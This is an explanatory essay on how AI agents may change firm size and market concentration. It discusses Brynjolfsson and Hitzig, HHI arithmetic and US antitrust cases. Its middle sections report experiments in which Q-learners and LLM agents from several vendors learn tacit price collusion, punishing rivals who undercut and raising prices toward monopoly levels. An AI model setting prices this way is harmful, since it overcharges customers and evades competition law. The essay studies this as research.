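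*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives a different reason to expect firms to grow. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could not run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge and cannot easily pass it on. The paper argues that AI can turn this knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and that it also lets headquarters process far more data.

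They build on the property-rights theory. If only the manager of a café knows what the neighbourhood likes, the manager should own the café, because ownership rewards the effort of learning. Once headquarters can have the same knowledge, it may do better to own all the cafés and coordinate them. With N cafés, of which headquarters can handle K, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

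λ > (N/K) × (1 + α·(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of its value that the manager could realise alone. Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only five of them, λ has to be above 2.49. If it can handle all ten, λ only has to be above 1.24. If λ is 1.5, the condition holds once headquarters can handle nine.

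Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mainly from older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today. That fits the theory, but mergers and cheaper transport could also have caused much of the rise, and nearly all of it happened before AI agents existed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that some decisions will stay local, for example where cases are too rare to learn from or where the law requires a human on site.

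### What would tell the predictions apart

Evidence about who does the work and who owns the agents would help more in choosing between these theories than headcount or the number of solo businesses. A founder with no employees and $10 million in sales runs a tiny firm by headcount but a fairly large one by sales. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Sam Altman's forecast of one-person companies worth a billion dollars when they discuss growing concentration, while Klein and Wieczorek could cite the same companies as examples of small firms that buy what they need from outside. The growing number of solo businesses is compatible with all of these theories.

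| Theory | What should happen as firms adopt AI agents | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and Wieczorek: unbundling | Firms buy more finished work from independent suppliers, especially where knowledge changes quickly | Firms use many more agents but run them all themselves |
| Hadfield and Koh: data and copying | Experienced firms have lower costs than newcomers that use the same model | Newcomers catch up within months |
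| Brynjolfsson and Hitzig: central knowledge | Decisions move from branches to headquarters, and large firms then buy up independent ones | Branches get more say, or independents with the same tools hold their ground |

Researchers could measure unbundling by value added as a share of revenue. That share is 40% for the booking business. It would fall if the founder replaced half of the AI workers with outside specialists. But it also falls when a company replaces employees with rented AI, even if the company still directs all the work. Researchers therefore have to separate spending on models and computing from spending on finished work.

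More than one theory could be right, because they may describe different parts of the economy. Klein and Wieczorek themselves expect a few huge companies to run the systems that connect many small specialists. The average firm could then get smaller while the largest ones grew.

### Twenty firms that may be nine

Suppose that twenty firms sell booking software to clinics, with 5% of the market each. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Here it is

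20 × 5² = 500.

The US merger guidelines of 2023 class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so this one looks very competitive. Now suppose that twelve of the firms let one vendor's model set their prices, and that it sets them as a single owner would. The twelve then count as one firm with 60% of the market, and the index is

60² + 8 × 5² = 3,800.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. That number falls from 20 to about 2.6, although no firm has bought another. The index depends heavily on how the firms are grouped, and would be only 1,400 if the twelve firms formed three rival groups of four.

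Twelve firms that run on the same model can still be separate competitors, since the model might serve each founder separately and undercut the other eleven. If their prices move together, the reason may simply be that copies of the model make the same mistakes, such as underestimating demand. Whether the right figure is 500 or 3,800 depends on how the models behave when they compete.

### How pricing programs learned to collude

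Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2020. Two sellers competed over many rounds, and a simple learning program set each one's price. These programs, called Q-learners, keep a score for each price in each situation and gradually favour the prices that have earned the most. They couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both returned to the high price.

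Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that economists still dispute what such results mean. Some think the programs collude only because they haven't tried enough alternatives. There is also evidence from real markets, where a study by Assad and colleagues found that in German towns with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

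Language models need much less practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) put GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. According to Lee, they soon charged more than competing sellers would, and small changes in prompt wording affected how much more. In the plans they wrote for themselves, the agents often mentioned wanting to avoid price wars.

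Lee studied sellers using models from different companies. Four firms sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. Every round, each firm's model received the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, then set a new price. Competing firms would charge 1.33 in this market, and a single owner of all four would charge 2.05. At 2.05, each firm has a strong incentive to undercut the others. If three firms charge 2.05 and the fourth charges 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 per round, while each of the others drops to 0.08.

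Lee tested eleven combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The table shows the results when all four firms used the same model. A score of 0% means profits matched those of competing firms, and 100% means they matched those of a monopoly.

| Model used by all four firms | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
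| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

At 79%, each firm earns more than twice what it would under competition. The GPT firms weren't competing either, but they raised prices so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. The result therefore depends heavily on which model the firms share.

Using different models didn't reliably protect customers from collusion. Overall, mixed markets were about as collusive as those where every firm used the same model. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models in them, because Gemini started with the highest prices. Those that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude lowered its prices when its rivals did. Only markets with all four models were clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly found that, in a market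 where firms choose quantities instead of prices, two firms using models from different companies colluded about as much as two using the same model.

Lee also found that in mixed markets, Gemini firms usually held the highest price, while Claude and DeepSeek firms charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. A regulator that punished whoever raised prices first would miss the firms that benefited most.

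### What makes collusion break down

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that collusion is easier to disrupt than the earlier experiments suggest. Its agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The researchers told "patient" agents to value future profits and "short-sighted" agents to care only about the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
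|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Differences in patience or data mattered much more. A short-sighted seller can't credibly threaten a long punishment, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't tell when the rival has cheated.

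Prices were close to the competitive level with five sellers, which is a good reason to doubt that twelve booking firms would collude simply because their founders chose the same model. But the number of sellers at which collusion fails isn't fixed. Lee's cheap models colluded strongly in markets with four sellers, and agents in Anthropic's market experiment matched each other's prices in groups of up to eight. None of the experiments described here had twelve sellers, and many used small or inexpensive models, which may behave differently from the best current ones.

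A vendor could also make all twelve firms charge high prices without relying on the models to work out how. Hadfield and Koh point out that vendors of AI agents have a reason to sell agents that are good at keeping prices high, because customers would pay more for them. If the vendor used one program to set all twelve prices, the number of sellers would hardly affect them.

The evidence on whether an instruction can prevent collusion is mixed. *Institutional AI* found that banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while external monitoring and penalties did. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded when told to avoid collusion. A founder who wants to compete honestly should include the instruction, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on it.

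High prices alone don't show that a group of firms behaves as one agent, since each may be afraid of a price war. The other firms' response to a change in one firm's costs is better evidence. Suppose the cost per product rises from 1 to 1.20 for one of the four firms in Lee's market. If the firms compete, the other three raise their prices slightly, from 1.331 to 1.345, because a rival has become more expensive. A single owner would lower those three prices from about 2.05 to 2.03, to keep customers who turn away from the more expensive product. An observer could look for the same difference among the twelve booking firms when a supplier raises its prices for only one of them. The expected changes are small, so the observer would need many such events to be confident.

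### When US law counts a group as one

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. An agreement needs at least two parties, so courts have to decide who counts as separate. The leading case is *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984). Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing. When a former Regal executive ordered equipment to start a rival business, Copperweld sent the supplier a warning letter, and the supplier backed out. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict because a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary have the same interests, and so can't conspire with each other under section 1.

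The Court limited this single-entity doctrine in *American Needle v. NFL* (2010). The NFL's 32 American football teams licensed their logos through a joint company and argued that they acted as one entity in doing so. The Court disagreed, because the teams had separate owners and could have competed to license their logos. The test was whether the arrangement joined independent centres of decision-making, whatever its legal form.

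The booking business would almost certainly count as one entity. The founder owns the company, and the AI agents have no legal personality and own no property, so two agents agreeing on a price would no more be a conspiracy than two departments of one firm doing so. The contractor is a harder case. A court would probably treat the contractor as part of the business while they do the founder's work, but a contractor who carried pricing plans between the founder and a rival would be connecting two separate businesses.

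The twelve firms that share a vendor have twelve owners, who each keep their own profits, so they would very probably count as separate, even if all twelve became algorithmic corporations, run by AIs but owned by different people. The firms themselves would argue that they were a single entity, because a single entity can't break section 1. The doctrine can therefore give a different answer from a behavioural test. It would treat the twelve firms as separate even if they responded to events exactly as one owner would, and it would treat a company as one entity even if its AI workers ignored each other.

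Because the twelve firms are separate, they can break section 1, but somebody still has to prove that they agreed to something. Similar prices aren't enough proof, and neither is the founders' independent choice of a popular model. The case would be much stronger if the founders had signed up because the vendor promised that their rivals would too, or if the vendor used one firm's confidential data to set another's prices. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, was about this kind of information sharing, and Keppo and colleagues see their results on unequal data as support for the case.

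Treating the twelve firms as one wouldn't necessarily help the clinics either. Section 2 of the Act covers single firms, but it only forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, and charging a high price isn't improper in itself. If the models learned to keep prices up without any agreement between the founders or with the vendor, the clinics could pay close to the monopoly price without anyone having broken either section.
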